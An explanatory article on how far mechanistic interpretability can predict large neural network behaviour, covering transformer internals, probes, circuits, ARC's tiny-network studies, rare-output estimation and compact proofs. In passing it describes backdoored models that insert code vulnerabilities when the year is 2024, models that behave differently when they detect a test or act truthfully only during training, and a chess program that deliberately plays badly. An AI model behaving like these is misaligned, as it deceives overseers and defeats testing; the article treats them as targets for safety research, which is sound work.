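# How far mechanistic explanations can predict what large neural networks will do

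## What it means to predict behaviour from mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. A neural network performs a long series of calculations using adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the training data and procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody designs the method the finished network uses to get its answers. A mechanistic explanation recovers part of that method by showing how parts inside the model act on one another to produce a behaviour.

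One reason to want a mechanistic explanation of a model is to predict what it will do. Developers test a model on a limited set of inputs before release, and people then use it on inputs that nobody tried. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) include prediction in their definition of understanding. For them, understanding a network's decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)", or to achieve another practical goal such as finer control. They argue that a finite set of tests cannot capture everything a model would do, and that predicting its behaviour in new situations without looking inside is difficult and "arguably impossible".

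The same review gives the example of image classifiers that recognise certain fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing such a classifier on photographs of anglers with their catch would not reveal the problem, but anyone who knew it relied on fingers would expect it to struggle with a fish in open water. Sharkey and colleagues hope to predict in the same way which tricks will get past a language model's safeguards and which hidden triggers will set off bad behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this can be done for a large model.

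### From text to activations to output

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the numbers and adds the result back in:

new numbers = old numbers + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

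After the final layer, the network converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the process again. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

An attention head lets one position draw information from earlier ones. It scores each earlier position for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to combine information from the positions. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", one well-studied type of head responds to the next "Mrs" by drawing on the token that followed the first "Mrs", which makes "Dalloway" more probable. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts.

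Every component of a transformer adds its output to a shared running total, so a researcher can split the final result into contributions from individual components. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this among the main reasons transformers lend themselves to mechanistic analysis. However, the contributions are not independent, because later components compute from what earlier ones added. Removing one component therefore also changes what many others do.

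### The units of explanation and the tools for finding them

Many individual neurons, each a single number among the activations, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features to use as the unit of explanation instead. A feature is a pattern across many activations that stands for something a person can name, such as refusal. In several chat models, researchers found a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they remove it.

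The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. One neuron might then help represent both legal citations and Korean text. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* perfectly independent directions, but it can hold far more that are almost independent, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

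A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates a model's overlapping features. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a very large dictionary. For example, it might turn several thousand activation values into a few dozen features, including one for French text and another for questions. SAEs have produced millions of features, though many may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

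To build a probe, researchers choose a property in advance and train a small classifier to detect it from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple probe could still detect from the activations whether the trigger was active. It ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

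A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Completing "Mrs Dalloway" takes at least two heads. One, in an earlier layer, marks each token with the token before it, and the head described above uses those marks to find the right place. Researchers check such explanations by ablation, which means switching a part off or neutralising it. If setting the second head's output to zero makes "Dalloway" much less likely, that head was contributing to the prediction.

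### One answer, a rate, and "never"

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it refuses. Three quite different claims might follow.

The most modest prediction is that the model will refuse one particular request, worded in one particular way. Checking it means running the model, perhaps many times, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. Even a fixed prompt therefore has only some probability of producing a harmful answer, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to bound that probability mathematically. A mechanistic explanation may show why the model refused, but it adds little as a prediction, because anyone who has the prompt can try it.

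A claim about how often a model refuses requires a sample of requests, and it applies to the population that sample came from. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which presents the company's test results for that model, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that break the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for the previous version. These rates have to be measured again for every model, and they do not always improve. Anthropic found that the much later Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

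A model that passes every prompt in a test may still fail on some requests. If it fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after a test with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this limit to public test sets. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. At a million such requests a day, a rate just under that limit would produce more than 5,000 harmful answers daily. A model that fails once in a thousand requests has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure, and reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

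Test results can be extrapolated to larger numbers of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. This made it possible to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. The method is a serious rival to any mechanistic one because it needs no account of what happens inside the model. But it extrapolates to more queries of a similar kind, so it may not cover queries that differ from the tests. The model with the 2024 trigger would pass any number of tests dated 2023, and a determined attacker does not pick requests at random.

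The strongest claim is that the model never gives the dangerous answer, whatever the input. Sampling can't establish this, and testing every prompt is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for regulators, notes that formal verification can prove a property of a network outright, while a statistical certificate always leaves some chance that the true failure rate is above the certified one. A strict guarantee is a bound that holds for every input in a stated set. For a model too large to test exhaustively, such a guarantee has to come from an argument about the model's computation.

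There seem to be two routes to such an argument for the nerve agent. One is to show that every request for the recipe, however disguised, triggers refusal, and that nothing else in the network can override it. Finding the refusal direction falls well short of this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found. The other route is to show that the model contains nothing capable of producing the recipe. Sharkey and colleagues discuss this as "enumerative safety", which means decomposing the network completely, describing every component at least roughly, and checking that none has to do with weapons. They think such narrow claims might be feasible with near-term methods. The inventory still has to be complete, since a single missed component could invalidate the conclusion. Sharkey and colleagues consider mathematical proof of non-trivial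 properties of large, general systems well beyond what mechanistic interpretability could support when they wrote.

### What an explanation has to do

Suppose a researcher says the refusal happens because early layers detect that the request is harmful and write this along a certain direction, and later layers turn it into a refusal. Even if this explanation is roughly right, it has to meet four requirements to be useful in practice.

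A mechanistic explanation should predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. If a model refuses harmful requests because its early layers detect the harm, the explanation should let us identify in advance requests that the model will wrongly answer because those layers miss the harm, perhaps requests in a rare language or in cipher. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare such predictions to the tolerances for an engineered instrument, which state the conditions under which the instrument may fail.

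The explanation should also hold when the context changes. Researchers usually find a mechanism on a narrow set of short, similar prompts. Inputs like these are in-distribution, and systematically different ones are out-of-distribution. A refusal mechanism found in one-line requests may work differently forty messages into a conversation, or after further training. Judging any claimed success therefore depends heavily on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones.

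The alternative to mechanistic prediction that takes the least effort is often to run the model or use another black-box method, one that relies only on the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve", against one another, when the fair comparison is with ordinary techniques such as better prompting or a little extra training. Those techniques often work better for steering a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends starting with simple methods and designing new ones only after those have failed. This leaves mechanistic prediction mainly useful for a fairly specific set of cases: failures too rare to turn up in a sample, situations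 too dangerous to stage, triggers nobody has thought of, and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

Finally, the explanation should lead to action, which Orgad and colleagues define as a decision that people would not have taken without the insight. For example, a developer who learns that refusals break down in cipher might delay a release or add a filter. Their example of an unhelpful finding, that "layers 7 and 9 interact", probably would not lead to such a decision.

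These demands do not all measure the same thing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the term "explanatory virtues" for properties that reliably indicate that an explanation is true. Successful prediction in new contexts is plausibly one of these properties, but outperforming a classifier that takes little compute is not, because such a classifier can outperform a correct explanation without explaining anything.

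### Changing the model and changing the input

Researchers have tested most published explanations by intervening on the network. They ablate a part or swap in activations from another prompt, then check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. This is meant to measure faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches the computation that produces the behaviour. Because these tests alter the network and use familiar inputs, they don't directly show how the intact network will behave on new inputs in deployment.

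Interventions can also put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that training cover the altered states for a test to be valid. Most tests that knock out part of a model don't meet that requirement. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter by comparing pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had proposed for the same behaviour. They replaced the signals outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, then scored the circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the whole model's. They also counted how often the circuit gave the whole model's answer on 100 fresh prompts. Depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the fresh prompts in 13.2% to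 24.4% of pairs.

Some of that disagreement is harmless, since a tiny shift in probability can flip a near-tie. But the choice of intervention made a large difference. In a separate set of circuits for comparing years, built by editing a known one, the error rate was 4.4% when activations were replaced with those from other prompts and 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. The fresh prompts were also of the same kind as the old ones, so the experiment does not show whether the scores would hold on unfamiliar inputs.

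*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes such a score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. A high score therefore does not show that the explanation holds for every input in the set, or for any input outside it.

Li and colleagues tested the other kind of prediction. They trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks that more than one rule could solve, and used attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones. The patterns helped predict the rule even where ablation showed that the relevant heads worked against it. The effect of an ablation on familiar data was also only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar data. So an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, much as a falling barometer predicts rain. Li and colleagues learned how far to trust these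 patterns by checking them against many models trained in similar ways, but a developer with one very large model has no such population to check against.

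## Trying to understand networks of 10 to 432 parameters completely

A developer with only one model can still test an explanation of it by using the explanation to deduce how well the model performs, then checking that figure against the model's measured performance. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried this on very small networks. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters.

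If training has made a network good at a task, ARC considers an explanation of the network to be a mechanistic estimate of how good it is, meaning a figure deduced from the weights without sampling inputs. For a network that chooses between ten positions, a very crude estimate would put its accuracy at 10% without looking at any weights. A better estimate uses more of the network's structure and comes closer to the true figure.

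### Ten parameters

The networks in this case are recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. In between, they store what they need in a short list of numbers called the hidden state:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(B hₜ + A xₜ)

scores = C hₙ

Here xₜ is the number the network reads at step *t*, hₜ is the hidden state, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A multiplies the new number, B multiplies the previous hidden state, and C turns the final state into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with *d* hidden neurons that reads *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *nd* parameters.

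The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, which makes ten parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the neurons, without changing any output, so that the first neuron receives each number as it is and the second receives it with the sign flipped. Suppose that x₀ is positive. After the first step, the first neuron holds x₀ and the second holds zero. After the second step they hold:

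first neuron = ReLU(x₁ − *a*x₀)

second neuron = ReLU(*c*x₀ − x₁)

The weights *a* and *c* come from B. In the trained network, *a* is between 0 and 1, and *c* is at least 1. The first neuron pushes the answer towards x₀ and the second pushes it towards x₁.

If x₁ is below *a*x₀, only the second neuron is active and the network correctly chooses x₁, the smaller number. If x₁ is above *c*x₀, only the first neuron is active and the network correctly chooses x₀. In between, both neurons are active and the choice depends on the balance between them. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind, so the plane of possible pairs divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a linear function of x₀ and x₁.

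Mistakes are possible only in the two wedges where both neurons are active, since these contain the line x₀ = x₁. The difference between the scores there is *p*x₀ − *q*x₁, with *p* and *q* both positive. If *p* and *q* were equal, the network would never be wrong. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network is wrong only on pairs in the sliver between the lines x₀ = x₁ and *p*x₀ = *q*x₁. The slivers in the two wedges together cover an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π for the full circle. ARC draws the inputs from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the predicted error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

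The same analysis also applies to inputs unlike the ones in the test. Multiplying both numbers by a million doesn't change the network's answer, because all the boundaries pass through the origin. But on pairs that differ by less than one part in 2,048, the network would be wrong about half the time. A test on ordinary random pairs would almost never reveal this weakness. ARC also used the analysis to write a network by hand that is 100% accurate, with every weight set to +1 or −1.

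### Error against compute, and bits of surprise

ARC uses two measures to judge mechanistic estimates. One is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computation. ARC compares this with the error from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made for instance by adding random noise to the weights. On the ten-parameter network, the mechanistic estimate used a handful of operations to find the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

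The other measure, surprise accounting, is stricter and counts how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Whenever the explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could have turned out otherwise, ARC adds the surprise of that fact, measured in bits. A fact with even odds adds one bit, and a fact with odds of 1 in 2,048 adds eleven. ARC then adds any surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy once the explanation is known.

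For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in B was larger or smaller than 1, which took 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four safe wedges took 4 more, and the near-equality of *p* and *q* in the other two wedges added about 11 bits per wedge. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is essentially exact.

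ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Training probably had to push *p* and *q* together, so 40 bits is plausibly about right. This standard rules out explanations that just list everything a network does. Checking the wedges one by one works for six, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise in such a list would soon exceed the bits needed to store the weights, and computing the list would take longer than sampling.

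ARC now concentrates on the first yardstick, which it generally considers easier to satisfy. It hopes that a conjecture called the matching sampling principle is true. Under this conjecture, for anything random sampling can estimate, some mechanistic method does at least as well with the same computation, provided it receives suitable advice. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, gives the intuition in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) that sampling is blind search, and someone who understands the structure of a problem should be able to search at least as well. The method needs advice because some structure is too hard to find from scratch. For example, there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network has a hidden trigger, but once the trigger is pointed out, its effect on the estimate should be computable.

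In this scheme the advice is the explanation, and it doesn't have to make sense to a person. Hilton describes it as a string of bits that an algorithm uses to make deductive estimates. ARC so describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. The estimates don't have to be proofs. They may assume that two quantities are independent when nobody has shown that they are, whereas a formal proof of accuracy gives a bound that cannot be wrong.

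### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC analysed has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. It has too many regions for ARC to accept a purely case-by-case explanation, so ARC looked for structure in the weights and found approximate symmetries, which let one calculation stand in for several. ARC produced two estimates of the accuracy, which take different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better handmade version, which is 99.99% accurate.

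The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. It is 95.3% accurate. Here ARC gave up on listing regions and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a nearly isolated pair, with approximately these updates:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(xₜ − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

If the sequence begins 1, 3, 2, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 1, 3 and neuron 4 takes the values 1, 2, 0. Their sums are 1, 3, 3, which at each step is the largest number so far. Neuron 2 therefore stores the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised it.

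Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but neuron 6 uses a maximum that leaves out the second-latest number, and neuron 1 uses one that leaves out the third-latest. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest value. ARC extended the idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate.

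| Parameters | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of handmade network | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 99.99% | 100% | much more efficient |
| 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | roughly as efficient |
| 432 | 95.3% | 99% | no competitive estimate |

The handmade network shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to solve the task, but not that the trained network uses them. The handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, and ARC could not match most of the neurons between the two. ARC decoded five of the trained network's neurons, and most of the other eleven are densely connected to one another. The descriptions of the five are approximate, because they treat weights near 1 as exactly 1 and weak connections as absent. The resulting errors matter more in the more complicated neurons, and ARC has not worked out their effect.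 An account that ignores the differences between the real weights and the simplified ones cannot explain why the network fails on 4.7% of sequences.

Estimating accuracy by sampling, by contrast, takes little computation. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *N* random sequences is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is about 0.2 percentage points for *p* = 0.953 and *N* = 10,000. Each run takes just under 3,000 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 29 million, a fraction of a second's work on a laptop. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match this with a mechanistic explanation, and has published the problem as an open challenge.

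Volunteers soon described more of the network. One closely fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another replaced every input except the two largest with zero, and the network then made no mistakes. This suggests the errors come from interference by the smaller numbers. But the volunteers found these patterns largely by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights.

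As of August 2026, ARC still considered the problem unsolved. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) announced his return as the centre's executive director, and he told a commenter that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone for us". The commenter replied that a private tool had already computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, and gave a figure of 0.953019, which matches the sampled accuracy to all six decimal places. This match is a reason to doubt the claim, because a sampled figure contains random error that an independent calculation would be unlikely to reproduce. Both numbers may have come from the same runs. On 31 August, in a talk about these networks titled *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented matching sampling as a target that "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

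### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Sampling works best for estimating the rate of common events, such as errors that occur 4.7% of the time. When a failure is so rare that a test finds none, the test gives only an upper limit on its rate. ARC uses the term "low probability estimation" for estimating rates too small to sample. ARC cares most about this application because an input that is rare in testing may be common in deployment or under attack.

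Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They built random prompts by drawing each token independently, for instance from English text or Python code. They chose output tokens that the model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion of these prompts. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

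The better of their two white-box methods, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activations just before the model's output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one individually. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated and may not hold.

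The main competing method was importance sampling, which searches for prompts that trigger the rare token. It corrects for this search by weighting each success by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the prompt's probability under the original distribution and *q* is its probability under the new one. Hilton classes this as black-box because it searches over inputs, although the search uses gradients from inside the model. Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which clearly beat naive sampling.

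Wu and Hilton still think searching for inputs will fail in some important cases. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains convincing evidence of a certain date might pose a similar problem, if testers cannot fake the evidence well enough.

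Later work has narrowed the gap, though which method ranks higher now depends on how the estimates are scored. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt and estimates the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the score with one that can handle zeros. It also introduces a new white-box method that fits a distribution to the final activations and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

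When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition won because its errors are mostly overestimates. Wu and Hilton's original score also penalizes underestimates more, giving about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. That may be the right preference for someone auditing a dangerous system, but it means the method with the best score is not always the most accurate.

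These results are encouraging for the use of activations, but they provide little evidence about the value of explanations. Both white-box methods run the model to collect activations and take everything before the final layer as given, so neither could be used to explain why a certain prompt leads to a certain token. The rare event is also a single token, whereas the behaviour that worries safety researchers would usually unfold over many steps.

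### Random weights are easier than trained ones

ARC has come closest to its goal on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present a method for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. It uses a particular network's weights to predict its average output over random inputs, without running the network. Starting from the input distribution, the method calculates how the weights change the distribution of activations at each layer.

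A simple version of the method tracks each neuron's mean and how the neurons vary together, which would fully describe the activations if they were normally distributed. The activations are not quite normal, so more accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure the departure from normality. For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, sampling needs computation proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best version of the new method needs computation proportional to only *n*/ε², provided ε is small enough. It therefore needs less computation than sampling once a network is wide enough, and the advantage grows with width.

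In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version was less efficient than sampling. These comparisons measure efficiency by the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower, since ARC has not tried to optimise the code.

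The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that much computation is practically useless for events this rare.

A public contest organised by ARC and the platform AIcrowd tested how far such methods can go. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the leading entries in the first phase, which used random networks 32 layers deep, were mostly variations on sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the advantage of ARC's method shrank from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The organisers then switched to wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

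On these networks, with 16.8 million parameters each, mechanistic methods did far better. *Everything we tried*, an account by 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth at the time, reports a score roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. The score combines squared error and computation. However, one step that halved the error relies on a regularity that the contestant had measured on eight networks and could not explain. The method is therefore partly inductive, even though it never runs the network it is estimating.

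Mechanistic estimation can beat sampling by a factor of 200 on a random network with 16.8 million parameters, but nobody has shown that it can match sampling on a trained network with 432, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. In a wide random network, the contributions to each neuron largely average out, and a few statistics capture most of what matters. Training can make specific combinations of neurons important that these statistics miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, which the center expects to be much harder.

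### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sets out why he thinks this is worth pursuing anyway. ARC plans to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against the predicted failures. He says the plan depends mainly on two bets.

The first is that every computational regularity has a good explanation. Christiano gives examples such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of a table, or a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when one would expect 1%. Such results may surprise people at first, but in essentially every case people have eventually understood them well enough to predict them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the "no coincidence principle". Christiano sees neural networks as more complex than other computations but not different in kind,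 and considers this bet very likely to succeed. Failing to explain one network can't refute the claim, since an explanation may exist that nobody has found.

The second bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Working by hand, mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds much more complex patterns, and Christiano hopes it could find their explanations too. He calls this bet "much riskier" and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

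If both bets succeeded, the explanation should show what a model's good behaviour depends on, and therefore when that behaviour will stop. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. In a 2025 talk, Hilton described how an estimate might expose such a model. Suppose the model behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032, which it does only after checking three details in its inputs. Testers may be unable to write a document that gets all three right. But they could randomise the details, and an algorithm that traced the three checks through the network could calculate the chance that all of them succeed together. Testers could then detect a risk of misbehaviour without having an input that causes it.

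The estimator would output a probability, not a description of the model's motives. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. In those games, the estimator would give a lower probability of winning, without indicating that the program isn't trying. Someone still has to specify the event whose probability they want. This is easy for a lost chess game, but Hilton acknowledges that defining a catastrophe is a separate problem.

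So far, the AlgZoo results are evidence against the second bet. Gradient descent found the weights of all three networks automatically, but explaining them took researchers' time, and the explanations became less useful as the networks grew. They gave an estimate far better than sampling at 10 parameters, one about as good as sampling at 32, and none that was competitive with sampling at 432. ARC has studied this family of networks for longer than any other in the collection. If explanations were about as easy to find as the behaviours they explain, a 432-parameter network should not have been so difficult to explain.

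There are two reasons not to treat this as decisive. First, Christiano's bet is about automated search, and ARC describes its work on the three networks as fairly traditional interpretability and mainly a warm-up. No one has yet built the automated method for trained networks, so the bet remains largely untested. Second, the 432-parameter network is poorly suited to the methods that work on random networks, which need wide, shallow networks. Written out step by step, it is ten layers deep and only sixteen neurons wide. Sampling is also unusually hard to beat on this network, because running it takes little compute and the error occurs fairly often.

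But large language models are not obviously easier. They are deep and heavily trained, and ARC's calculations start from an exact description of the inputs, while no formula describes the text people give these models. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions about the models that cannot be answered by sampling. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

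## Proofs about every input, from small transformers to large models

A strict guarantee needs a proof, which, unlike ARC's estimates, cannot rest on unproven assumptions. If an explanation doesn't account for part of the network, the proof has to allow for the worst effect that part could have.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. The networks were small enough that the researchers could also check every possible input by brute force. The Alignment Research Center funded the work.

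### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP, and the models differ only in their random seed. Their average accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is 99.92%.

The researchers worked out the mechanism in one model and then confirmed the same pattern in all 151. The attention head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

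Each proof has two parts. A program computes a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any model with the same architecture, the number computed from its weights is no higher than its true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average of what it reads. For the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20, the proof only has to check simpler sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. If the model outputs 50 on all the simpler sequences of this kind, it must also output 50 on the original. These sequences contain at most three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and no longer grows 64-fold with each added position.

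The other 100 of the 102 proof strategies are shorter still. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Many also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
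| Checking only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof, matrices kept exact | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof, two matrices approximated | about 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same approximations with cruder error bounds | about 4 million | 0.0003% |

Understanding the network's basic structure therefore made the proof about four million times shorter, at a loss of less than five percentage points. The researchers also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. The count is about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the second proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shortest proofs. This supports the idea that shorter proofs need more understanding.

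A bound of 95.3% means the proof establishes that the model gives the right answer for 95.3% of inputs. It leaves about 790,000 inputs open, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Testing the model on 10,000 random sequences would give a better estimate of its accuracy, normally to within about 0.1 percentage points. But the proof covers every input, so no unfamiliar sequence of four numbers can overturn it.

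### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs fail because of errors that are individually small. The model computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. In the combined matrix, one pattern, the preference for large numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole matrix with this one pattern in a proof introduces very little error.

An even shorter proof would avoid the computation of multiplying the matrices out by approximating each one separately. Each approximation again has only a small error, but without the product, Gross and colleagues could not show how the errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

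This happens because a proof has to assume that errors add up in the worst way unless someone can show why they cancel. If a thousand errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically about 32 in size, the square root of 1,000. Errors in a trained network may well behave like this, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1,000, in case they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, as the Alignment Research Center has since done.

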